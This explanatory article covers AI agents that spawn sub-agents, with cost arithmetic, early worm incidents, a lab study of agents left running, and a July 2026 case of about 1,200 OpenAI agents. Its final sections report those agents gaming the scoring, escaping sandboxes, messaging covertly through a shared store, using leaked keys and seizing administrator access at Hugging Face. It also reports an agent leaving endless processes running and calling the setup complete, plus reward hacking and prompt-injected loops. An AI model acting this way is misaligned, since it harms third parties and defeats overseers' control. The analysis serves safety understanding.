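# AI agents that spawn many sub-agents and learn from the open web: risks and safeguards

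## What sub-agents are and how a system learns from the web

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next action, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. Agents can search the web, run code and edit files, and many can also start other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The orchestrator is the agent that splits the task, starts the sub-agents and collects their results. Companies sell this arrangement for programming, research and office work, and it is productive. It also uses more computing than people tend to expect, takes in text from web pages that no person has read, and can be hard to stop. These worries became much less theoretical in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

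### The agent loop

Suppose a city official asks an agent how London, Stockholm, Milan and Singapore charge drivers for entering the centre, and what happened to traffic afterwards. A fairly short program does most of the work around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents run in much the same way:

1. The program puts together a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools (here a web search and a page reader) and the official's question.
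2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request for a tool, say a search for traffic counts in Stockholm.
3. If the reply contains a tool request, the program runs the tool and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The program sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model and carries on from step 2 until a reply contains no tool request. That reply goes to the official.

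In this basic form, the loop ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool. It doesn't track rounds or spending unless a developer adds that. The text of every web page also goes into the same prompt as the official's question. Codex labels the items in a prompt by role and priority, but the model still processes them as one long sequence. The model can therefore mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

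The prompt keeps growing, too. Providers bill model use in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. If each page adds 5,000 tokens and the agent reads forty pages, the last request contains 200,000 tokens, and the forty requests together contain 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or about 4.1 million. The total rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin describes how caching reduces the computation. The provider reuses its work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Caching doesn't keep the prompt within the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Codex uses compaction for that, replacing the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold.

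### Why an agent starts other agents

A cluttered prompt can make the model's answers worse long before the window is full. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes sub-agents as a "prompt management strategy" for this problem. In the official's case, the orchestrator starts four sub-agents, one per city. The Stockholm agent reads ten pages in a fresh context window and returns a paragraph, so the other 50,000 tokens never reach the orchestrator. In *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares a sub-agent to a browser tab where you can follow a tangent without losing the main thread.

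A running agent spawns, or starts, a new agent by making a tool request, as it does to use any other tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes a message describing the sub-task, and the sub-agent normally starts from that message without the earlier conversation. If the official asked for government statistics only and the orchestrator leaves this out of its message, the Stockholm agent has no access to that restriction.

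The evidence on speed is mixed. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, reports that systems of several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and write summaries for one another. They often took longer overall as well. In principle, four agents that read at once should finish before one agent that reads forty pages in turn. By the arithmetic above, they should also use fewer tokens, since four prompts that each grow to 50,000 tokens add up to about 1.1 million tokens sent. According to Anthropic, the benefit of using several agents is thoroughness.

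In *Agent Swarm*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI claims that its own product is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its figures for BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, imply a smaller speedup. "Critical steps", a measure that follows the slowest sub-agent at each stage, fell by about 40%, which would make a run about 1.7 times as fast if every step took equally long. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 33.3%. This looks closer to Anthropic's account than to Moonshot AI's claim of 4.5 times.

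Developers also split work so that each sub-agent can specialise. Anthropic reports that an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and a sub-agent may need only a few. Limiting tools can also make the system safer. The city readers, for example, need tools for searching and reading but not for sending email. This only works if the remaining tools are narrow. One of Anthropic's sample sub-agents, a code reviewer without the editing tools, can still change files through the command line.

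Even so, several agents are not the right default. Anthropic describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked equally well. In one experiment with separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents, the sub-agents used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work.

### Trees, parallel agents and peers

Sub-agents that can start their own sub-agents form an agent tree. Fan-out is the number of agents each one starts, and depth is the number of levels below the first agent. Each added level multiplies the possible size of the tree. Each agent reports to the one that started it. If the Stockholm agent hands Swedish documents to a further sub-agent, the orchestrator gets a summary of that sub-agent's summary, and the official reads a summary of what the orchestrator got.

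The official could instead open four sessions, one per city, and read the four answers. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* explains that background sessions of this kind in Claude Code report only to the person who started them. No agent coordinates the work, so the official has to compare the answers. A mistake in the Milan session normally doesn't spread to the others.

Peer agents can message each other directly. In Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that Anthropic leaves off by default, the members do this while working under a lead, and they can also share a task list. The Stockholm agent might tell the London agent to count vehicles rather than trips, which would help the comparison. It might also pass on a wrong figure that three other agents then repeat. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic reports that agents cooperate efficiently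 when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they face long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Agents may end up organized differently from how the developer arranged them. They can pass messages through any place where several of them can write, such as a shared folder. Newport recounts that the OpenAI agents of July 2026 communicated through hidden files and directory names. Many agents that work at once and influence one another, with or without a leader, are usually called a swarm.

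### How large the teams are

Default limits in current products differ a lot. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Subagents* for Codex (as of June 2026), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code (November) and its guide *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* (as of October), *Nested sub-agents and authentication* for the agent program OpenClaw, and Moonshot AI.

| System | Limits |
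| :- | :- |
| Codex | 6 agents open at once, one level deep |
| Claude Code, ordinary sub-agents | 20 running at once, three levels deep |
| Claude Code, workflows that a script coordinates | 16 running at once (adjustable up to 256), 1,000 in total per run |
| OpenClaw | 5 active sub-agents per agent, five levels deep |
| Agent Swarm | 300 sub-agents at once, about 4,000 steps |

These limits are defaults that users can change, except for Agent Swarm's maximum and the total of 1,000. OpenAI advises against allowing extra depth unless a task needs it, because a broad instruction can then trigger repeated rounds of spawning. Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks for them, whereas in Claude Code the model can choose to delegate.

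Everyday runs should use far fewer agents than the limits allow. Anthropic's usual guideline for a workflow is fewer than ten agents, though the user's prompt can override it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. OpenAI's July group, which had formed on its own, was even larger.

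### Three channels from the web to behaviour

People say an agent "learns" from the web to describe quite different processes, and the process determines how long a change lasts and who has a chance of catching it.

The most common channel is text that an agent reads during a task. Suppose one page wrongly states that Stockholm has abolished its charge. The claim stays in the Stockholm agent's context window and influences its next steps until the agent finishes or compaction drops the passage. The model has not changed, and a new session starts without the claim. But the agent may already have passed the error to the agents above it in a report, and it may pass on instructions in the same way. Anthropic warns that a sub-agent may have read pages the user never reviewed, and that their text can carry instructions aimed at the main conversation. Anyone who reads the sub-agent's transcript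 could notice these problems. Claude Code keeps those transcripts for 30 days by default, but an official who wanted a short comparison of four cities is unlikely to open them.

Persistent memory lasts longer because it consists of notes or files that an agent keeps and reloads in later sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code begins each session with two kinds: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. The model treats both as context, not as enforced rules. Suppose the Stockholm agent has persistent memory and records that a certain website is the best source on road charges. Later sessions start from that note, whether or not the site was any good, until someone edits or deletes it. The user can open the file and check the note, but the transcript that would explain it may be gone by then.

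Training changes the model itself by setting its weights, the numbers inside it. Ordinary use doesn't change them. When a developer collects web text and trains a model on it, the text influences the weights, and the effect reaches every user of that model for as long as it stays in service. Nobody can trace that effect to a particular sentence by looking at the weights, but the developer can inspect the training data, and outsiders can compare how different models behave. Newport cites research in which removing science-fiction stories about AI from the training text made a model less likely to talk in terms of AI running amok.

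Training can also make a model readier to spawn sub-agents, even if no web page describes the behaviour. Moonshot AI trained Agent Swarm's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and left the sub-agents' weights unchanged. The reward depended on the quality of the final result, the rate at which sub-agents completed their tasks, and how much work actually ran in parallel. Moonshot had to guard against the orchestrator creating meaningless sub-tasks to improve its score, an example of reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend).

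### Filters and containment

Parents who give a child a tablet can install a filter that checks each video and blocks those that look unsuitable, or they can load a dozen films and turn off the internet connection. The filter lets the child see far more, but it sometimes makes mistakes. The offline tablet doesn't depend on judging individual videos, and it works however clever the child is, unless the child can connect to a neighbour's open network.

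A content filter for agents likewise judges what an agent reads, writes or is about to do, and blocks what looks harmful. Containment limits what the agent can reach, regardless of what it reads or tries to do. The closest match to the offline tablet is a sandbox (an isolated computer environment where the agent acts) with no network connection. Martin's thousand agents had both protections. Each worked in a sandbox without internet access, and an automatic classifier checked every command before it ran.

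The official's agents cannot do their job offline. The closest alternative is an allowlist, a list of the only addresses an agent may contact, such as the transport authorities of the four cities. An allowlist would block a malicious blog, but it would also block a good independent study, and it would not catch a mistake on an authority's own site. These limits create real pressure to open the connection and rely on checking the text instead. Claude Code scans each sub-agent's report and flags passages that imitate the program's own messages, but Anthropic says this "isn't a substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach."

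### What "uncontrolled" means

A system of agents is uncontrolled if it has no limit on how many agents it runs or how much it spends, nobody watching it, and no reliable way to stop it. It need not be malicious. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Their definition of an agentic system includes "limited direct supervision", so working without a human watching is part of what makes these products useful. The practices they propose, which include limits on an agent's actions, automatic monitoring and a way to interrupt it, have to make up for the missing supervision.

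Most products have some of these controls, with gaps. Claude Code allows at most 20 sub-agents to run at the same time but doesn't limit the session's total, so the model can keep starting new ones as old ones finish. Anthropic limits each workflow run to 1,000 agents in total to prevent runaway loops. A warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues unless someone stops it. The ultracode setting removes both that warning and the cap of 20 on ordinary sub-agents.

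A progress screen helps only if someone watches it, and Newport complains that AI companies connect these loops to ever more powerful tools and leave them unsupervised for longer and longer.

Stopping a system is harder when it has many agents. If a user interrupts an agent team in Claude Code, the teammates keep running. Switching workflows off in the settings does not end a run already in progress. When a user stops a run, some of its agents' processes may keep running for a while, in which case Anthropic advises pressing stop again.

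## Runaway copying and spending, from early worms to agent trees

Long before language models, two network programs copied themselves out of control, even though their designers had given each a rule to limit the number of copies.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a local network. Many sat idle at night, running a memory test, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one large machine. Their program, which they called a worm, was made up of segments, each running on a different computer. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm was supposed to have and regularly sent its status to the others. If a segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and assigned one machine to find a replacement. That machine contacted other computers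 in turn until one reported that it was idle, then sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm over the network.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected, but never established, that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. New segments crashed as soon as they started, so the worm remained incomplete and kept looking for more machines. The rule about the worm's size was still working, and it drove the copying because the number of segments never reached its target.

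Nobody could tell which machines still had live segments, and some were in locked rooms. But Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special packet over the network that stopped every segment, whatever else it was doing, so nobody had to find the segments first. Someone still had to restart the 100 crashed machines by hand.

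Worms could also grow without any corrupted copy. If the cable between a worm's two segments failed for a while, each segment would treat the other as dead and recruit a new partner, so there would be two worms of two segments each when the connection returned. Shoch and Hupp made this less likely by having the segments exchange and check more information. They programmed a segment that repeatedly received no reports to treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, logged changes and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past certain limits. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

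Even the runaway worm could not have damaged anyone's files, because Shoch and Hupp had left out the software needed to write to a local disk. This is the same kind of containment as keeping a tablet offline.

### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. It broke into machines through software flaws and weak passwords. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely while using little computing time. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and attract attention, so he had the worm check whether a copy was already there and install itself if not.

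Morris also feared that administrators would program their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He expected this to do little harm because a copy stopped running when its machine shut down, typically every week or two. According to the court, he underestimated how often the worm would query each machine.

The safety of Morris's one-in-seven rule depended on how often the worm contacted each machine, which he had never measured. A machine that receives seven enquiries between shutdowns ends up with about one extra copy, which it can probably handle. But *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes a machine in Chicago that logged over 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. If all of those had reached the check, the rule would have produced more than 30 extra copies. A ratio of one in seventy would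 have produced about three.

Spafford read the code slightly differently from the court. In his account, one copy in seven became "immortal" and never looked for others, and this was probably the main cause of the overload. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes further faults in the check. Copies that started within a few seconds of each other could miss one another, and a copy that had decided to quit kept attacking for a while before it did. The check could also time out on a busy machine, and the new copy then stayed. Each extra copy slowed the machine further, which let more copies survive. A machine with several copies also spread the worm faster.

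The worm started at about 5 pm Eastern time and overloaded machines within hours. According to Spafford's chronology, it reached a machine at the University of Utah just before midnight, and within the next hour about 100 processes were waiting to run, compared with fewer than 10 on a normal evening. Princeton's main machine crashed with 68 waiting.

The worm had no stop signal, and Morris had deliberately made it hard to kill. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 am anonymously posted instructions for stopping it. Spafford says the post took well over 24 hours to get through. The court blames the delay on a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis point to administrators who had switched off their mail systems, which delayed some critical messages by up to twenty hours. Switching off mail didn't stop the worm, because it could also spread in other ways.

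Killing individual copies did little to stop the worm. A group at MIT's Media Lab mistook it for a local runaway program, killed the suspicious processes and saw everything return to normal. They worked out what it was only later. MIT's Statistics Center spent hours removing the worm while its own machines kept reinfecting one another. Disconnecting machines completely from the network worked, as did a simple change to each machine that researchers at Purdue published about 28 hours after the worm's release.

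Eichin and Rochlis found that the worm neither destroyed data nor tried to. Most of the harm came from the number of copies and the work of removing them. PARC had an easier problem, with only one building, cooperative users and a network that could still carry the stop packet, but it had also prepared that packet in advance.

### How fast an agent tree grows

Shoch and Hupp had already built something like an agent tree. Their animation program needed many machines quickly, and a single large worm gathered them too slowly. The controlling machine instead started one worm, which started several others, and each of those gathered three machines. Agents that start other agents gain speed in the same way.

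Let *b* be the fan-out of the tree and *d* its depth. The levels contain 1, *b*, *b*² and so on up to *b*^*d* agents. For *b* greater than 1, the total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

This holds because multiplying the sum, N, by *b* and subtracting N cancels every term except b^(d+1) − 1, so (b − 1) × N = b^(d+1) − 1.

Suppose the city official from the previous section asks about road charges worldwide. The orchestrator starts ten agents, one per country. Each country agent starts ten city agents, and each city agent starts ten more to read individual documents. With *b* = 10 and *d* = 3, the tree has (10,000 − 1) / 9 = 1,111 agents. No agent has started more than ten others, which looks modest when each agent is considered alone. Of the 1,111 agents, 1,000 are on the bottom level, where the official is least likely to look.

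If each agent writes 200,000 tokens, including its reasoning, the total is 222.2 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's flagship model at $40 per million output tokens, so the output alone costs about $8,900. If the document readers each start ten more agents, the tree has 11,111 agents and the output costs about $89,000. This tenfold increase far outweighs the savings from Fable 5.2 being a fifth cheaper than its predecessor.

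Reading web pages adds to each agent's cost. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent that reads ten pages of 5,000 tokens each sends 275,000 tokens of page text in all. That costs $2.20 at the full input price of $8 per million tokens, or roughly 45 cents with the caching described earlier, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for text it has already processed. Output is still the larger part of the bill for agents that write as much as these do, at $8 per agent.

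The formula also shows why a limit on fan-out alone is weak. With five sub-agents per agent and the five levels that OpenClaw allows, a job can grow to 3,906 agents unless some other limit applies first. A cap on how many agents run at once slows the spending but doesn't reduce the total. If the official's 1,111 agents ran twenty at a time for ten minutes each, the job would cost the same and take a little over nine hours, so the whole bill could build up overnight.

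Real trees rarely fill up like this. An orchestrator might start four agents for one question and none for the next, so *b* is an average and the formula gives only a rough size. The size still depends heavily on that average. With three levels below the first agent, a tree has 15 agents in total if each agent starts two others, and 40 if each starts three. Without a depth limit, a tree dies out only if its agents start fewer than one sub-agent each on average, which depends on the model's judgement of how much help a task needs.

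### Anthropic's research system in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to search the web. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with constant updates.

The endless searching follows from the agent loop. An agent can stop once it finds the document it is looking for. Otherwise, the loop continues until the model stops searching, because there is always another search to try and no web page shows that the document was never written.

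Anthropic's main remedy was to add rules to the prompts about how much effort a task should take. Simple fact-finding should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, whereas the early system had used about fifty agents on simple questions. A direct comparison might need two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten sub-agents. Vague instructions also wasted effort. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

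These rules are guidance in a prompt, so they work only when the model follows them and correctly recognises a simple question. Anthropic says it preferred good heuristics to rigid rules, but it also set explicit guardrails to stop agents from spiralling out of control. A counter in the program that starts the sub-agents would enforce a limit even when the model misjudged the task.

Even in normal operation, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. The multi-agent system therefore used nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent, which is within Anthropic's general range of 3 to 10 times. All these figures describe older models, and current ones may delegate better or worse.

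The extra tokens did improve results. A lead agent with sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A runaway is therefore harder to recognise from the bill, since a system working on a difficult question also spends a lot. Telling the two apart requires a rough estimate of what the question should cost.

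### A laboratory study of agents left running

The research system stopped after each answer, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran around the clock. The study used six agents in OpenClaw, four running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own isolated virtual machine. It also had persistent memory and an email account, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

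The agents had two ways to act without a new message from a person. A "heartbeat" woke each one every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and scheduled jobs could run at set times. But they seldom used either unless someone told them to, and people started most of what they did.

The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it got stuck in a loop, answering messages it had already answered. They had not specified when a message counted as finished. They eventually fixed the problem by restricting the agent to unread mail.

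They then tried to cause loops on purpose in four ways. In the first test, someone asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash sensibly stopped after checking for about three minutes.

The second request was a trap, because each check would change the file Ash was watching. Ash wrote two small programs to do the job, started them in the background and said the setup was complete. Neither program had a condition for ending. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left both programs running and offered to build a more scalable version.

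Next, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed duplicate. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

In the last test, someone told Ash and Flux to answer every message from each other with their thoughts and a further question. The February text of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The version on the project's website, which links to the raw logs, reports that it lasted about one hour, after which the agents ended their own relay jobs. The shorter figure appears to be a correction. If so, the agents stopped a loop that nobody had told them to end, which counts somewhat against the study's more alarming conclusions. By then they had also started a new project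 of their own, a protocol for coordinating agents.

The background programs are the stronger evidence. They came from a fairly ordinary-sounding request, and they could outlast the conversation because they no longer depended on the model. A user who closed the chat would have had no reason to think anything was still running. Shapira and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which prompt injection caused endless loops of actions more than 80% of the time. A request like the one Ash received might therefore come from a web page.

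Another test exhausted storage. A researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember all their conversations, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working. The attachments might have filled a small mail server even if no agent had been involved, so the test is weaker evidence about agents than the summary suggests. But the agents had accepted an open-ended storage job from someone with no authority over them, and had not told their owner.

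The researchers got the idea for the loop tests from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. At MIT in 1988, people made the opposite mistake and thought a worm was a local fault. In both cases, the activity on one machine looked much the same whatever the cause, so people needed to know who or what had started it.

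Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and didn't estimate how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, so a careful owner would run into fewer of these problems.

### Load on other people's websites

The agents in that study mostly used up their owners' resources. A research agent also uses other people's, since every page it reads comes from somebody's server. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a risk framework from Singapore (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), lists "overwhelming the database with poor, inefficient, or repeated queries" as a failure that an agent can cause without any attacker. An agent can overwhelm a website in the same way.

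If each of the official's 1,111 agents requests twelve pages, they make 13,332 requests. These would hardly matter if they were spread over a day and a few hundred websites. If they all went to one transport authority within ten minutes, its server would have to handle about 22 requests a second. Many would probably be for the same pages, since sub-agents with separate context windows have no record of what the others have read. An allowlist could make this worse, because it keeps agents away from malicious pages by sending all of them to the same few sites.

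Early worms caused similar problems. At the end of a large test at PARC, up to 120 machines would request the memory test from the same server at once, and it could not handle the load. Shoch and Hupp had each machine wait a random time before sending its request. The Morris worm also repeatedly attacked sites it couldn't infect. According to Spafford, the University of Pennsylvania had no vulnerable machines but logged 210 attempts over 12 hours. Its administrators could not make the senders stop.

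### Do bills and rate limits solve this?

Agents that spend money on a model often have to stop when the credit runs out or the provider refuses further requests. If the official has paid $500 in advance and the provider checks the balance before every request, the agents in the tree can't spend much more than $500, however many more they try to start.

That limits the official's spending but can leave the work unfinished. At $40 per million tokens, $500 buys 12.5 million tokens, enough for about 62 of the 1,111 agents to finish. If all the agents run at once and share the tokens equally, each stops after about 11,000 and none finishes. A budget that the orchestrator can read and divide up in advance would serve the official better.

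Many customers are also billed after use, so an alert at $500 helps only if somebody reads it and can stop the agents. If the provider totals spending once an hour and the whole tree finishes within the hour, the first alert arrives after the agents have spent the $8,900.

Rate limits restrict how fast an account can spend. At a million output tokens an hour, the official's tree would take just over nine days to finish and cost $40 an hour. That gives someone nine days to notice, but if nobody does, the final bill is the same. The runaway tree may also use up the allowance of other people who share the account.

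Neither kind of limit catches a loop that uses few tokens or none. The 60,000 tokens reported in the longer account of the relay between Ash and Flux would cost $2.40 even if all of them were billed at Fable 5.2's output price. Ash's two background programs used no more tokens once they had started, so the model bill could not have revealed them. The bill also doesn't show a full mail server or the kind of clogged job queue that a group of identical agents caused in one of Anthropic's experiments.

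The account holder usually pays first, but may not have caused the problem. In the laboratory study, people who didn't own the agents set off the loops at the owner's expense. Websites can also face extra traffic and lose staff time, and a cap on the official's account doesn't limit either.

The number of processes a machine could run eventually limited the Morris worm, and some machines failed completely when they reached that limit. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, and Morris was fined $10,050.

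## How 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group and attacked Hugging Face

The group that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no parent agent, unlike an agent tree. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for an evaluation, gave each its own task and meant them to work in isolation. A few found a place where they could leave messages for one another, and others came across the messages while looking for ways to complete their own tasks.

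Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports that appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, but could remove non-public information from their report.

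Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, often in large trees of agents and sub-agents. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how well the attacking group coordinated. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents did and why.

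### Notes in a shared store, May to July

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet access, but agents often need to install software. OpenAI therefore ran a store of software packages inside its own network, using a product called Artifactory. Many sandboxes shared this store, so an agent in one sandbox could leave messages there for agents in others.

On May 8, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It tried to get them through the store and failed, but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file, and wrote a note in the store asking for it. According to OpenAI, this was the first message. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them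 write files, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

The store had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and on May 26 agents got online by making it send requests for them. Other agents that day reached the web by a separate route and wrote files to Hugging Face, using login keys that its users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around this time, but training continued.

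On June 11, OpenAI began training the model that would do most of the damage. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, takes this date from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI wanted the model to be persistent and good at working with other agents, and had no plans to release it. During training, the message board and the route to the internet were both available. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on this model. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public but was running here with reduced safeguards.

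The agents gained administrator control of the store on June 26. The next day, a security alert led on-call staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff decided they didn't need to stop it. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it offline, as the Morris worm had overloaded university machines.

This time the responders found that agents had taken control. They closed the hole, removed the shared login and brought up a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased all the messages. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the people leading the response, although its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

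### The new board of July 8

The main evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Of these exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are probably impossible. Most of the agents in the group were stuck on these 198, which accounted for 93% of the tasks the group discussed on the board.

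Some agents had found a new way to exchange messages by about 4 pm on July 8 (all times are UTC). Around 11 pm, an agent started the main message board. It named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the flaw in its exercise could never lead to the flag, and it had noticed other agents using the same store. It could create folders there with names that other agents could read, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas.

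The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the agents still shared a store. Within three hours of the founder's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. The group grew because agents kept searching the store and OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. Limits on fan-out or depth would not have prevented this, since no agent had to start another.

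### The attack, July 9 to 13

The agents were mostly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, so that they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have useful information, because researchers publish datasets there, including records of other agents attempting similar exercises.

On July 9, agents took over a computer environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and began using it as a base outside OpenAI. Meanwhile, the founder had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found login keys that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. It posted them for everyone. OpenAI counts 14 working keys, all with permission to write to the site.

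Later that day, agents took milder steps, trying to open accounts and asking the owners of private datasets for access. A few requests succeeded, others got no answer, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots.

At about 4:40 am on July 11, 38148c made a Hugging Face server return internal files, including the company's own credentials. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack. Over the next hours, that share rose above 90%. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents on the board in this period, so at least 480 of them took part. About 700 of the 1,200 participants attacked Hugging Face at some point. Of the roughly 500 who never did, at most 53 were on the board during those hours. The rest had finished earlier or arrived later, so their not taking part is little evidence of whether they would have refused.

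Around 4 pm, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, agents went from controlling one process on that server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, of which 7,677 (roughly 44%) took place on July 11. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the first recovered action at 2:28 am on July 9, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face's live systems.

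At about 1:30 am on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including JAN183411 and the other main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process killed the agents, because none had mentioned that so many budgets were about to run out together.

Losing its leaders slowed the group but didn't end the attack. That afternoon the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials, and shortly after midnight they downloaded its private source code. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. Some agents saw that their keys no longer worked and decided to wait for the service to recover. One reported on the board that its key had stopped working.

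### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Other agents were still active inside OpenAI. On July 13 they regained administrator control of the package store, and nobody at the company noticed for six days.

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in. The company did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

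On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the store, and this alert finally led to an answer. That same day, agents gained administrator access to a group of machines that OpenAI used for research. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model. They used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store to make themselves administrators again. The earlier agents' discoveries thus reached a new model through leftover files, without any training.

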